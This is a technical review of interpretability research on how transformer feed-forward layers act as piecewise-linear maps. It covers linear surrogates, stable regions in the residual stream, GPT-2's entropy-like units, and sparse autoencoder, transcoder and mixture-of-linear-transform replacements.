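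Humayun and colleagues call this *region migration*. They point out that a classifier's function has to bend most at its decision boundary, so a good spline should have its regions there. They can't explain why the migration happens so late. Giving more of the images random labels delayed it, and making the network wider made it happen earlier.

Batch normalisation weakened or removed the effect. In a ResNet-18 trained with it on ImageNet, the number of boundaries near the images kept rising. Humayun and colleagues attribute this to batch normalisation shifting each layer's boundaries towards the training data. Black and colleagues tested a version of InceptionV1 that uses batch normalisation, which may be one reason they found such a small difference between classes.

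A decision boundary also marks only a narrow kind of difference in meaning. It separates inputs with different labels, and two very different-looking 7s have the same label. A language model has tens of thousands of possible next tokens, and a small change in context can shift the probabilities of many of them at once.

The fall near the data also occurs in models with GELU, if we count a boundary wherever a unit's input is zero. Humayun and colleagues saw it in a small transformer trained on modular addition and in a 12-layer GPT trained to predict the next character of Shakespeare. Fahradyan and colleagues also saw it in the Pythia language models, where it happened earlier in training than in the small networks. They suggest that the larger training set is the reason.

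They also tried to reverse the effect in a small ReLU network with skip connections, trained on handwritten digits. When they zeroed the largest activation entering the last layer, the number of regions on a slice rose from 3,083 to 4,558, and boundaries were again dense around the images. In the language models, they measured only how many boundaries lie close to real tokens, and boundaries could move away from every token without ending up between tokens that differ in meaning.

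### Stable regions in the residual stream

A different approach starts from the output. In July 2024, Stefan Heimersheim of Apollo Research reported that small changes to a real activation hardly affect GPT-2's output, so the activation sits on a plateau. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to newer models.

They took two prompts and recorded the residual stream after the first layer, at the last token. Call these vectors A and B. They then ran the model on the first prompt, but replaced A with a blend, A + α(B − A), and raised α from 0 to 1 in 50 steps. At each step they measured how far the final layer's output had moved:

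d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

Here F stands for the remaining layers, run on the first prompt. If F were affine, d(α) would rise in a straight line.

Janiak and colleagues gradually moved Qwen2-0.5B's activations from those for one prompt to those for another and measured how the output changed. Between "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "in", the output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. Between "She opened the dusty book and a cloud of mist" and the version ending in "dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate. They conclude that the first pair lies in two different *stable regions*, areas where small changes barely affect the output, and that the second pair lies in one.

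They repeated the test with 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books, on Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The typical curve was nearly straight in untrained models and became sharper with training and model size. They report similar results for GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not for Gemma, and don't explain the difference.

Stable regions seem to be far larger than spline regions. Between two prompts, Janiak and colleagues usually saw one jump in the output, while hundreds or thousands of Qwen2-0.5B's gates changed sign. In the main text they call their evidence on size indirect, because they haven't measured the stable regions' size or counted them. Stable regions are also defined differently, as places where the output changes little. Thousands of unit boundaries can cross one if each changes the map only slightly, or if their effects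 cancel.

### Are the stable regions about meaning?

Janiak and colleagues say they do, but their examples fit a simpler explanation, that the boundaries follow differences in the last token. They sorted pairs of prompts by the steepest slope of the curve, scaled so that a straight line has slope 1. Pairs with a slope below 1.2 consistently ended in the same token, and pairs above 10 ended in different tokens. In one of the pairs with the straightest curves, the prompts end in "scratched the varnish from the" and "but shall be content to produce the", which have little in common except the word "the".

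The method makes this likely. It replaces only the last token's vector, after a single layer, when that vector still depends heavily on the token itself. Two copies of "the" should therefore start close together, and any smooth function looks straight over a short enough distance. Because of the scaling, the results don't show how short the distance is. To show that meaning matters, we would have to compare similar and dissimilar pairs that are equally far apart after the first layer.

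In larger Qwen2 models, the difference between similar and dissimilar prompts was also smaller. Janiak and colleagues suggest that more capable models make more precise predictions, even for very similar prompts. The country-blending experiment by Gurnee and colleagues fits that suggestion, because the activation jumped from one country to the other even though two countries in the same sentence are the same kind of input. Stable regions may therefore separate individual concepts more often than broad kinds of input such as place names.

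The plateaus may not need a special explanation either. One reader of Heimersheim's report argued that a model which behaves correctly on real text shouldn't be very sensitive to small variations in that text. If so, plateaus would appear in any good model that reads information from fixed directions.

Work from 2025 on GPT-2 Large connects the plateaus to the feed-forward layers. Holding those layers' outputs at their average over the blend removes the plateaus, while doing the same to attention makes little difference. The plateaus are almost the same in a version of the model without normalisation. Each layer flattens the plateaus a little more and sharpens the jump between them.

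The number of GELU units that change sign per unit of distance also rises at the jump, but not for a pair of prompts without plateaus. This is the closest evidence so far for the second prediction in a language model, because unit boundaries are more concentrated where the output changes quickly. But it rests on a few example prompts, and it doesn't compare pairs that differ in meaning with pairs that don't. A change in the next-token prediction can come from a change of grammar as easily as from a change of subject, as with "very" and "in". It is therefore still unclear whether boundaries in language models follow meaning or just the output.

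## Do groups of tokens in a trained model have linear maps of their own?

Before asking whether place names or verbs have their own maps, we need to know how well a single map works for all tokens. To measure this, researchers run text through a model, record the inputs and outputs of one feed-forward layer, and fit one affine map to them by least squares. They then replace the layer with this *linear surrogate*. If the model predicts text as well as before, group-specific maps could improve little on the single map.

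### One map for every token

For Gaussian inputs, the surrogate's matrix equals the average Jacobian. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) uses this to compute the best linear fit directly from a layer's weights. For a ReLU layer, the fit's matrix is W₂PW₁, where P is D with each unit's one or zero replaced by the share of inputs for which that unit is on.

If the two-unit network's inputs x₁ and x₂ are independent and standard normal, the first unit is on for 24% of inputs and the second for 50%. The surrogate's slopes are then 0.24·(1, 1) − 2·0.50·(1, −1) = (−0.76, 1.24). These equal the average of the four wedges' slopes, weighted by each wedge's share of the inputs, but they are not close to the slopes of any single wedge.

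The formula also applies to a group of tokens with roughly Gaussian inputs if we replace P with the shares for that group. Two groups therefore have different best matrices only if some units are on more often in one group than in the other. With GELU, each unit's average slope replaces its share.

Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, fitted a surrogate to every feed-forward layer of three small models with 12 blocks each. GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160m use GELU, and llama-160m uses SwiGLU. Each fit used about 15,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, a fifth of them held out to measure R². Numbering the layers from 0, the results were:

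| Layer | GPT-2 Small | Pythia-160m | llama-160m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 11 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The two GELU models have nearly opposite profiles. GPT-2's fit is best near the start and worst in layers 5 to 9, while Pythia's mostly improves with depth from layer 4. Whipp concludes that training, not architecture, determines how linear a layer is. The activation function can't be the whole explanation, since both models use GELU, but they also differ in architecture. Pythia computes attention and the feed-forward layer in parallel from the same stream, while GPT-2 computes one after the other.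 Training several copies of one model from different random starts would separate the effect of training from that of architecture.

Individual scores are uncertain. GPT-2's layer 10 scored 0.67 in this survey, 0.74 in a run with about twice as many tokens, and 0.43 in a five-fold cross-validation. The overall profile was more stable. When Whipp repeated the survey on *Moby-Dick* and on a book of mathematical puzzles, each model's profile had a correlation of at least 0.95 with its Wikipedia profile. However, Whipp fitted a separate surrogate to each text, so this shows that a layer is about equally linear on all three texts, not that one map works for all three. Testing the Wikipedia surrogate on *Moby-Dick* would have been a simple check for group-specific maps.

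The fitting method also affects how linear a layer appears. When Whipp trained GPT-2's layer 1 surrogate by gradient descent for 3,000 steps, R² reached only about 0.25, although the exact least-squares solution scores 0.95. Gradient descent was very slow because the inputs vary far more in some directions than in others. A researcher who relied on the unfinished fit would have wrongly concluded that the layer was strongly nonlinear.

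### Is the rest quadratic?

SwiGLU units multiply two functions of the input, so the part that a surrogate misses might be quadratic. To test this, Whipp kept each surrogate fixed and added a *bilinear* term, a weighted sum of 16 products of two linear functions of the input. The term hardly helped, with a median gain in R² below 0.01 across the 36 layers and a maximum of 0.13. Layers with more left to explain didn't gain more (the correlation between gain and unexplained variance was 0.004).

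This result rules out only a simple kind of quadratic structure. Each feed-forward layer in llama-160m has 3,072 gated units, each of which computes its own product, and 16 products can't reproduce them all unless most are redundant. Whipp therefore allows for structure spread over many units and for higher-degree terms.

A full quadratic can fit much better, at least on an easier problem. Belrose and Rigg fitted one to a ReLU network with a single hidden layer, trained on handwritten digits, and it explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. Between about 500 and 4,000 training steps, the linear fit became much worse while the quadratic fit barely changed, so the nonlinearity the network learned in this period was largely quadratic. No comparable full quadratic exists for these language models, where it would need 295,296 squares and products for each output.

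### Why a close fit can still be costly

Whipp also put each surrogate into its model and measured the rise in perplexity on Wikipedia text. Before any replacement, perplexity was 64 for GPT-2 and 41 for llama-160m. A high R² turned out to be a poor guide to the cost:

| Layer replaced | R² | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, layer 0 | 0.79 | 2.6 |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 1 | 0.95 | 1.1 |
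| GPT-2 Small, layer 10 | 0.67 | 5.5 |
| Pythia-160m, layer 0 | 0.92 | 52 |
| Pythia-160m, layer 1 | 0.45 | 63 |
| Pythia-160m, layer 10 | 0.86 | 12 |
| llama-160m, layer 0 | 0.96 | 76 |
| llama-160m, layer 1 | 0.47 | 19 |
| llama-160m, layer 3 | 0.98 | 40 |

R² gives the most weight to the outputs that vary most, so it can be high even when most outputs are predicted poorly. Suppose one of a layer's 768 outputs has variance 100,000 and the others have variance 1. A surrogate that predicts the first output perfectly and the mean for the rest has an R² of 0.992. GPT-2's layer 2 is close to this case. Its overall R² is 0.996, but the median R² of its individual outputs is only 0.16, and a rank-one matrix gets at least 90% of the full surrogate's R². Pythia's layer 0 has a lower overall R² of 0.92, but it is closer to linear across its outputs. Their median R² is 0.89, and a matrix needs rank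 376 to reach 90% of the full surrogate's R².

Outputs that vary little can still matter to later layers. In layer 0 of llama-160m, adding the bilinear term raised R² by only 0.002, but the replacement then increased perplexity by 43 instead of 76. Errors in an early layer also pass through every later layer, which may explain why many of the replacements that increase perplexity most are near the start.

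A surrogate can also fit poorly without raising perplexity much. In two layers of TinyLlama, a SwiGLU model with 1.1 billion parameters, the surrogates had R² values of only 0.04 to 0.07, and they predicted the typical output less accurately than its mean would. Yet replacing either layer raised perplexity by only 2.9 to 5.1, from 19.8. If a layer adds little to the residual stream, or what it adds has little effect on later layers, even a bad surrogate does little damage. A small rise in perplexity is therefore weak evidence of linearity unless we also know how much perplexity rises when we replace the layer's output with a constant.

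Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found that the matrix that turns GPT-2 Small's final vector into token scores almost ignores about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 directions. A few units in the last feed-forward layer write almost entirely into these directions. They still affect the predictions because they make the stream vector longer, so the final normalisation shrinks everything else, including the differences between token scores. The model becomes less confident, but its ranking of the tokens hardly changes. A surrogate could therefore make large errors in these directions and still get most of the ranking right.

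### What surrogates cost in larger models

*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, a paper by Balogh from March 2026, measures the cost of surrogates in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Balogh fitted each surrogate to 10,000 tokens and replaced one layer at a time:

| Model | Layers tested | Cheapest layer | Most expensive layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 23 of 24 | layer 8, +1.6% | layer 23, +12.3% |
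| GPT-2 Large | all 36 | layer 5, +0.4% | layer 31, +3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 5 of 12 | layer 5, +8.6% | layer 2, +117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 6 of 24 | layer 12, +3.1% | layer 6, +28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 6 of 16 | layer 6, +7.4% | layer 2, +31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | all 32 | layer 10, +1.9% | layer 0, +513.2% |

Replacing most layers in the two GPT-2 models does little harm to performance, while each Pythia model has at least one layer whose replacement does severe harm. Balogh suspects that the architecture explains the difference. In GPT-2, attention has already combined information from other tokens before the feed-forward layer runs, which may leave less for that layer to compute. Whipp concludes the opposite. Comparing several training runs of one architecture would help to decide between them, but that experiment is missing here too.

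Balogh's and Whipp's measured increases in perplexity don't always agree. For the first layer of Pythia-160M, Balogh reports an increase of 16.9%, or about 8 points, while Whipp reports 52 points. They used different samples, text lengths and fitting methods, so small differences between layers deserve little weight.

Replacing several layers at once also raises perplexity by more than the single-layer increases would predict. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing any one of layers 4 to 15 raises perplexity by about 2%. Compounded over all 12 layers, that would be a rise of at most 35%, but replacing them all raised perplexity by 246%. Balogh had fitted each surrogate to the original model's activations, and the errors of earlier surrogates change the inputs to later ones.

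Balogh then replaced four middle layers with surrogates and retrained the rest of the model on Wikipedia text. This lowered perplexity by 10.2% from the original model's, but retraining the unmodified model lowered it by 14.8%, so the surrogates did worse than the layers they replaced. Balogh nevertheless takes the 10.2% drop as evidence that the nonlinear layers had been harmful. A version that learned to mix the surrogates with the original layers lowered perplexity by 17.3%, though Balogh tried this on only one model. Whipp ran a similar control, retraining only layer 1 of GPT-2 Small. Perplexity fell by 20.7 points with the original layer and by 6.9 with the surrogate.

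### Choosing between the surrogate and the full layer

A surrogate that fails on average may still work for some tokens. Balogh tested this with a *gate*, a linear classifier that uses the layer's input to route each token to either the surrogate or the full layer. Balogh measured how much the surrogate increased the model's loss at each token, then trained the gate to separate tokens with below-median increases from those with above-median increases.

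In GPT-2 Medium, gates sent an average of 40% of tokens to the surrogate, usually raising perplexity by less than 1%. The gates were not good at classifying individual tokens. Their AUC, the chance of ranking a random token from one class above a random token from the other, was only 0.54 to 0.61, where guessing gives 0.5. Balogh explains that the surrogate barely increases the loss on most tokens. At layer 12, the median increase was 0.003, while the top 5% of tokens had increases of at least 0.45.

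But even a random gate would reduce performance only slightly. Using the surrogate for all tokens at layer 8 reduces performance by 1.6%, so using it for a random 40% should reduce it by about 0.6%. A small reduction alone doesn't show that the gate selected the right tokens. At four layers, the gated model slightly outperformed the original, but the largest improvement was 0.10%, which could easily be chance in a test on 12,000 tokens.

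Balogh also looked for tokens that always need the full layer. At layer 12, 221 tokens had a high average error in one set of Wikipedia articles when a linear map replaced the layer. Of the 149 that appeared in other articles, only 47 still had a high error, and the correlation between the two sets of errors was 0.04. In fiction it was −0.06. Some of this drop is expected, because a token could make the list with as few as ten occurrences, and many probably made it by chance. Even so, 13 features of a token, including its frequency and part of speech, explained at most 1.3% of the variance in error.

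Balogh attributes the drop in performance to context instead. At layer 23, a gate given only the contextual part of the input had an AUC of 0.605, compared with 0.567 for one given only the token's embedding. But token type had an AUC of 0.607 in the same comparison, so this is weaker evidence than Balogh suggests that context matters and token identity doesn't.

These tests all measure how badly one shared linear map fails. A gate sends each token either to that map or to the full nonlinear layer. Since there is no second linear map, gating can't show whether the tokens sent to the full layer have a linear map of their own.

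### Clusters with a shared surrogate

The same limitation affects the clustering test in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*. Balogh reduced the inputs of layers 1, 12 and 23 in GPT-2 Medium to 50 dimensions and sorted 15,000 tokens into 20 clusters by their position in that space. The surrogate neither consistently worked nor consistently failed within any cluster at any of the three layers.

The absolute value function |x| shows why this doesn't rule out separate maps. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the best single line is the constant ½. Its error ranges from −½ to ½ for both negative and positive inputs, so the two groups would look equally mixed by this test, even though each has an exact linear map, −x for negative inputs and x for positive ones.

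A shared surrogate can also fit well overall and still be wrong within each group. Suppose inputs between −1 and 1 have the output −x, and inputs between 9 and 11 have the output 20 − x. A single line fitted to both groups has a slope of 0.97 and an R² of 0.95 because it captures the difference between the groups' averages, but within each group the output falls as x rises. Groups of tokens could therefore have their own linear maps whether the R² values in Whipp's survey are high or low.

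The test for clean clusters was also strict. It compared each cluster's average loss with the spread of losses among its tokens, which is wide because the loss on a single token is very noisy. With about 750 tokens per cluster, two clusters could have reliably different averages and both still count as mixed.

### Polynomials within clusters

*The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, also from March 2026, comes closer to testing group-specific maps. Balogh tried to predict the part of a GPT-2 Small layer's output that the surrogate misses, using polynomials of degree 2 to 7. Across highly nonlinear layers, R² never exceeded 0.06. Balogh then grouped the tokens with five clustering methods and fitted a polynomial within each cluster, but the best R² was 0.021. The one exception was paragraph breaks, which a simple polynomial fitted well.

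If every token in a cluster followed the same affine map A′x + c′, and the surrogate were Ax + c, the surrogate's error would be (A′ − A)x + (c′ − c). This error is affine in x, so even a first-degree fit would capture it. A very low R² when fitting the error is therefore evidence against the clusters having their own maps, provided the fit could have detected them.

Whether it could depends on how Balogh built the polynomial. A full cubic in 50 variables has 23,426 terms, and there were only about 7,000 training tokens, so the polynomial could match those tokens almost perfectly and still fail on new ones, even if the cluster had an exact linear map. A smaller polynomial might use only the powers of each variable, such as x₁, x₁² and x₁³, without products such as x₁x₂. Its 151 terms would be few enough to fit, and it would find a linear map in those 50 variables, but it would fit many smooth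 functions poorly. For independent x₁ and x₂ with mean zero, no sum of powers explains any of the variance in x₁x₂.

Balogh's sensitivity checks suggest that the experiment used the smaller polynomial. For a cubic at layer 9, R² stayed between 0.028 and 0.043 as the number of variables rose from 10 to 100 and the penalty on large coefficients changed a thousandfold. A full cubic in 100 variables would have 176,851 terms, more than the 100,000 tokens in the data, so its results would probably have been much less stable. If this reading is right, the experiment is modest evidence against linear maps for these clusters, but poor evidence for Balogh's broader conclusion that the layer has no smooth structure. The experiment also can't detect a map that depends on the discarded directions. In GPT-2 Medium, 50 dimensions kept only 37% to 61% of the variance in a layer's input.

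The clusters also aren't regions, so this failure is only weak evidence about groups defined by which units are on. Balogh examined those groups next.

### Eight units in GPT-2's last layer

The unit that Balogh found to be mutually exclusive with seven others is unit 2123 in layer 11, the last in GPT-2 Small. The seven are on for most tokens, and counting how many of them are on sorts about 500,000 tokens into eight groups:

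| Units on, out of seven | Share of tokens | Unit 2123 on | Average length of layer's output | Rise in perplexity without the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 94.7% | 194 | 43.3% |
| 1 | 3.8% | 83.6% | 156 | 32.6% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 56.5% | 126 | 31.6% |
| 3 | 5.2% | 24.4% | 102 | 26.7% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 10.3% | 89 | 19.1% |
| 5 | 19.1% | 4.5% | 82 | 17.6% |
| 6 | 29.2% | 1.4% | 76 | 14.7% |
| 7 | 25.9% | 0.5% | 70 | 10.1% |

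Balogh calls this *binary routing*. On this account, the on/off states determine whether a token needs nonlinear processing, and the continuous values control what that processing does.

The last column shows that the layer matters more for some groups than for others, but a perfectly linear layer could produce the same pattern. The layer's output is almost three times as long for the first group as for the last, and removing a longer vector should usually do more damage. Replacing the layer with a shared surrogate, and then with group-specific ones, would show how much of the effect is nonlinear and whether the groups need different maps.

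Setting unit 2123's output to zero changes perplexity by less than 0.1% in every group, so the unit doesn't control the route. Balogh compares it to a display that shows the result of a vote without affecting it. The small change in perplexity also limits how much the unit can contribute to group-specific maps. The unit is on for nearly all tokens in one group and almost none in another, so its term should be one of the clearest differences between the two groups' best linear maps. Yet removing that term barely changes the predictions. If the maps differ in a way that affects predictions, the difference must come from many other units.

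Balogh describes the layer's contribution to the last group as noise, because the layer lowers the average probability of the correct token. That description is doubtful, since removing the layer raises the group's perplexity by 10.1%. Both results can be true because perplexity rises sharply when a correct token gets a very low probability. Suppose a model gives two correct tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01 with the layer, and 0.6 and 0.001 without it. Removing the layer raises the average probability from 0.255 to 0.301, but raises perplexity from 14 to 41.

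### What counts as "on"?

*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026), an April follow-up, describes the same eight units as part of a larger "exception handler" of 27 units. The groups depend heavily on the threshold. In that paper, unit 2123's output is above 0.1 for 70.9% of tokens but above 1.0 for only 11.3%, and Balogh counts only the second set as exceptions. The 11.3% figure matches the earlier paper, where the unit is on for about 11% of tokens.

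For many of the remaining tokens, the unit's output is around 0.3, which corresponds to a gate value of about 0.67, so a unit that counts as off can be two-thirds open. Balogh's threshold is an output of 1.0, which a GELU unit reaches when its input is about 1.14, well above the zero input at which a ReLU unit would switch.

For the other units, *Darkness Visible* counts a unit as on when the absolute value of its output exceeds 0.1. This includes GELU outputs below −0.1, which come from inputs between about −1.5 and −0.25, where a ReLU unit would be off.

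The two papers also disagree about which tokens are in each group. In the first, the tokens with none of the seven units on are mostly function words such as "the" and "to", and the next word is easy to predict (perplexity 5.4). In *Darkness Visible*, this group is 27% paragraph breaks and rare word fragments, the model is least confident there, and function words dominate the group with all seven units on. The group with none on also contains 2.3% of tokens in the first paper but 0.1% in *Darkness Visible*. Different thresholds might explain these differences, but we can't yet say which kinds of token the groups represent.

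Stolfo and colleagues had given another account of unit 2123 two years earlier, listing it among six *entropy neurons*, their name for units that write into directions the output matrix maps almost to zero. They estimate that about 80% of the effect of such units in GPT-2 Small goes through the final normalisation. At least three more of the six, units 584, 2378 and 2910, appear in Balogh's exception handler. On Stolfo and colleagues' account, these units adjust the model's confidence rather than choose between kinds of processing.

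Balogh's ablations fit this account fairly well. Five units, including 2123 and 2910, supply 54% of the length of the layer's output on exception tokens, but removing them raises perplexity by only 0.2%. Removing 20 of the handler's units raises it by 2.1%, compared with 16.9% for removing the whole layer in the earlier paper. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) similarly finds that removing the three strongest units of this type from GPT-2 Medium changes the spread of the predicted probabilities much more than the loss.

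### How much do the on/off states tell us?

Balogh also tested whether units' on/off states carry as much information as their exact outputs. A classifier used eight units to identify the quarter of tokens with the largest surrogate errors. It got 79.2% right from the on/off states and 78.8% from the exact outputs, and Balogh concludes that rounding them to on or off loses essentially nothing.

But always answering "not in the top quarter" would be right 75% of the time. Both classifiers beat that by only about four points, so a difference between them would be hard to see. Rounding did lose information on another task. When predicting the length of the layer's output, R² was 0.36 with exact values and 0.22 with on/off states. So the states of these eight units are informative, but far from enough to determine what the layer does to a token.

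This study defines nonlinearity by the size of the surrogate's error, while *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* uses the increase in the model's loss. That may be why one paper finds clear grammatical patterns and the other finds almost none. As with R² and perplexity, a surrogate can make large errors on function words without changing the prediction much. The papers also use different GPT-2 models.

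### Other layers and larger models

*The Discrete Charm of the MLP* reports weaker versions of the pattern in several other layers of GPT-2 Small, but *Darkness Visible* searches all 12 layers and concludes that only the last, layer 11, has a readable structure. It measures the overlap between two units with *Jaccard similarity*, the number of tokens for which both are on divided by the number for which at least one is on. The highest value in any other layer was 0.384, compared with 0.998 for the known units in layer 11.

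The automatic search seems unable to support that conclusion. When Balogh ran it on layer 11, the highest similarity it found was 0.123, so it missed the structure already known to be there. It could have missed similar structures in the other layers too.

The evidence from larger models has a similar gap. Balogh looked for the pattern in GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large by checking the units with the same numbers as in GPT-2 Small. Balogh acknowledges that unit numbers don't correspond across separately trained models, so these were in effect eight arbitrary units. In GPT-2 Medium, Balogh also examined layer 11, in the middle of the model, although the follow-up predicts that the structure will appear in the last layer. Unit 2123 was on for about 2% of tokens in every group there. A new search in the last layer of each model could still find a similar arrangement, or show that it is specific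 to GPT-2 Small.

Balogh suggests that a small layer may switch sharply because it has too few units to do anything smoother. If so, the pattern should be stronger in narrower models and reappear when researchers prune larger ones. Balogh also describes the results as compatible with the spline theorem, but any other result would have been compatible with it too.

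## Can the many maps be reduced to a few that people can read?

A complete list of a layer's region-specific maps would be exact, but it would be useless as an explanation because there are more regions than tokens. We need a small set of maps that each apply to many inputs, and a rule for when each one applies. A single linear map is too simple to approximate many layers, and Black and colleagues had no way to break a region-by-region description into readable parts.

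In a ReLU layer, each region's matrix is a sum of pieces vᵢwᵢᵀ, drawn from one set that all regions share. A layer the size of GPT-2 Small's has only 3,072 of these pieces, but they are hard to read because hundreds can be active for one token and many units respond to several unrelated things. Researchers have therefore looked for other pieces, with only a few active at a time. They usually learn these from the model's activations, so the new pieces may fit the layer's outputs without matching how the layer computes them.

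### Shared pieces or separate maps

A *sparse autoencoder* turns an activation vector x into a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the vector from the list. In the TopK version, the encoder computes W_enc x + b_enc and keeps only the K largest entries. The decoder multiplies each kept entry by that entry's dictionary vector and adds the results.

Once we fix which K entries survive, both steps are affine, so the autoencoder is piecewise affine. Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025) prove in *SplInterp* that the regions form a power diagram. Each entry's centre is its encoder row, and its weight is the same as in the max-affine formula. The encoder keeps the K entries whose centres are nearest after subtracting the weights.

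The number of regions can still be very large, because choosing 32 entries from 32,000 allows about 5 × 10¹⁰⁸ combinations. But all the regions share the same 32,000 vectors, so the dictionary is small.

Sharing across regions reduces accuracy. Budd and colleagues work out the best autoencoder when every region can have its own map. It describes an input by the region's average plus the input's position along the few directions in which that region varies most. But the first number in the code might then measure one thing for place names and something unrelated for verbs. In their small experiment with 100 points in three clusters on a plane, the sparse autoencoder had a lower error than replacing each point with its cluster's average, but a higher error than using the average plus one direction per cluster.

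These results concern the autoencoder's regions, not the language model's. An autoencoder is trained to reproduce its input, so its target function is the identity, which is a single linear map. Its regions come from the limit on how many entries can be active, and it would have them even if the language model were linear.

Budd and colleagues also use the theory to train autoencoders. The encoder alone determines the regions, so their method alternates between adjusting the encoder by gradient descent and solving exactly for the best decoder. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, this worked better than ordinary training for ReLU autoencoders, especially with little data. It worked worse for TopK autoencoders and became unstable when K was small.

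### Sparse mixtures of linear transforms

Researchers often describe what a layer does to its input by training a *transcoder*, a much wider feed-forward layer that imitates the original with few units, called features, active at once. Anthropic researchers found that transcoders can split a computation into very small pieces. For addition, the transcoders learned something like a lookup table, with one feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9.

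Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, a preliminary post from mid-2025 on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, propose larger pieces. Their replacement layer, which they call a MOLT, computes

f(x) = Σ φ(e_t·x − b_t) · U_tV_t x, summed over the transforms t

Here φ is an activation function, and φ(e_t·x − b_t) is a gate that sets how strongly transform t applies. U_tV_t is a matrix of limited rank. A penalty during training keeps most gates closed. The best mix found had 16 transforms of rank 32 for every one of rank 512, with intermediate numbers of transforms at the ranks in between.

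When MOLTs and transcoders were trained to imitate the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, even the smallest MOLTs had a lower error than transcoders with the same number of active pieces and 1,024 times as much training computation. On a different, 18-layer model, the MOLTs' Jacobians were also more similar to the original layer's than the transcoders' were. This similarity is better evidence than a low error alone, which is a poor measure of whether the slopes match.

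However, comparing MOLTs and transcoders at the same number of active pieces favours MOLTs, because each of their pieces is larger. A transcoder feature has two vectors, one to read the input and one to write the output. A rank-32 transform has 65 vectors, including its gate, and a rank-512 transform has 1,025. Lindsey and colleagues matched the total number of parameters, but a person trying to understand one token would still have far more to read for each active transform than for each active feature. They also point out that the higher rank explains much of the better Jacobian match, because a transcoder with 50 active features can't have a Jacobian of rank above 50.

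A MOLT is also not a short list of affine maps. If φ is ReLU, an open gate multiplies a linear function of x by an affine one, so the output is quadratic in x. A rank-one transform would then be a ReGLU unit, and a rank-512 transform would be 512 ReGLU units that share a gate. If the original layer also uses gated units, a MOLT may fit it better just because both multiply functions of the input.

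The gates are mostly readable; one opens on full stops and another on Spanish text. The transforms they activate are harder to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues first looked for the pairs of input and output features that each transform connects most strongly, but couldn't make sense of the results. They had more success tracing how features affect one another on particular prompts. Even then, some transforms seemed redundant, such as a "France" transform that connected a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature.

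Training creates these gates from scratch, so they needn't follow any boundary in the original layer. The results support the idea that a sparse set of gated linear maps fits the layer well, but they don't show that the layer's own region-specific maps fall into the same groups.

### Thousands of maps with a shared core

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, independently developed a similar method, the *Mixture of Decoders*. It keeps a full set of hidden units z, as in the original layer, and applies a few of many matrices to them:

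f(x) = Σ a_n W_n z, summed over the active matrices n

The gates a_n depend on x, and only the K largest stay open. For GPT-2 Small, the replacement layer has 21,490 matrices, which would take about 51 billion numbers to store separately. The whole layer has only 37.7 million parameters because every matrix shares the same core, D, and rescales D's outputs by its own 768 multipliers.

The active matrices therefore combine into D and a single set of 768 multipliers, so the maps differ much less than their number suggests. The maps also act on z, which has already passed through GELU or a gated unit. All of the original kind of nonlinearity remains, spread over thousands of hidden units, even though the gates may be easy to read.

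Oldfield and colleagues tested the method on four models with up to 3 billion parameters. It gave a better trade-off between accuracy and sparsity than transcoders, including transcoders with an added linear map. It was competitive but not clearly better on tests of how well single gates detect and steer concepts. Versions with GELU or gated hidden units were much more accurate than versions with ReLU, so the fit depends on more than switching between linear maps.

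### Do the learned pieces match the layer's own units?

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* checks this for 13 public transcoders on Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. It calls a transcoder feature a *neuron feature* if its input and output directions both closely match those of one unit in the original layer. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, neuron features were a minority of the dictionary but accounted for 58% to 83% of all feature activations.

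Neuron features also accounted for almost all of the transcoder's match to the layer's Jacobian. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the layer's. Neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, while the remaining features reached only about 0.05. Throughout the late layers, keeping only the layer's own most active units did at least as well as the transcoder and required no training.

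A matrix with a similarity of 0.3 to the layer's Jacobian captures only about 9% of the Jacobian's squared norm, even with the best rescaling. Both methods therefore miss most of the local map, though the missing part may matter little for the model's predictions.

The original units also preserved those predictions better, but only after the researchers trained a linear correction to their combined output. Without it, the predictions were poor. Transcoders still reconstructed the layer's output more accurately, which suggests that some of what they learn has little effect on the model's predictions.

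Training a second transcoder from a different random start is another way to tell real features from arbitrary ones. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 reappeared in the second transcoder, and 7,600 of those were neuron features, which are copies of units. With a million features, 22,000 reappeared, but only 10,500 were neuron features. Neuron features are therefore not the only stable ones, at least in very wide transcoders.

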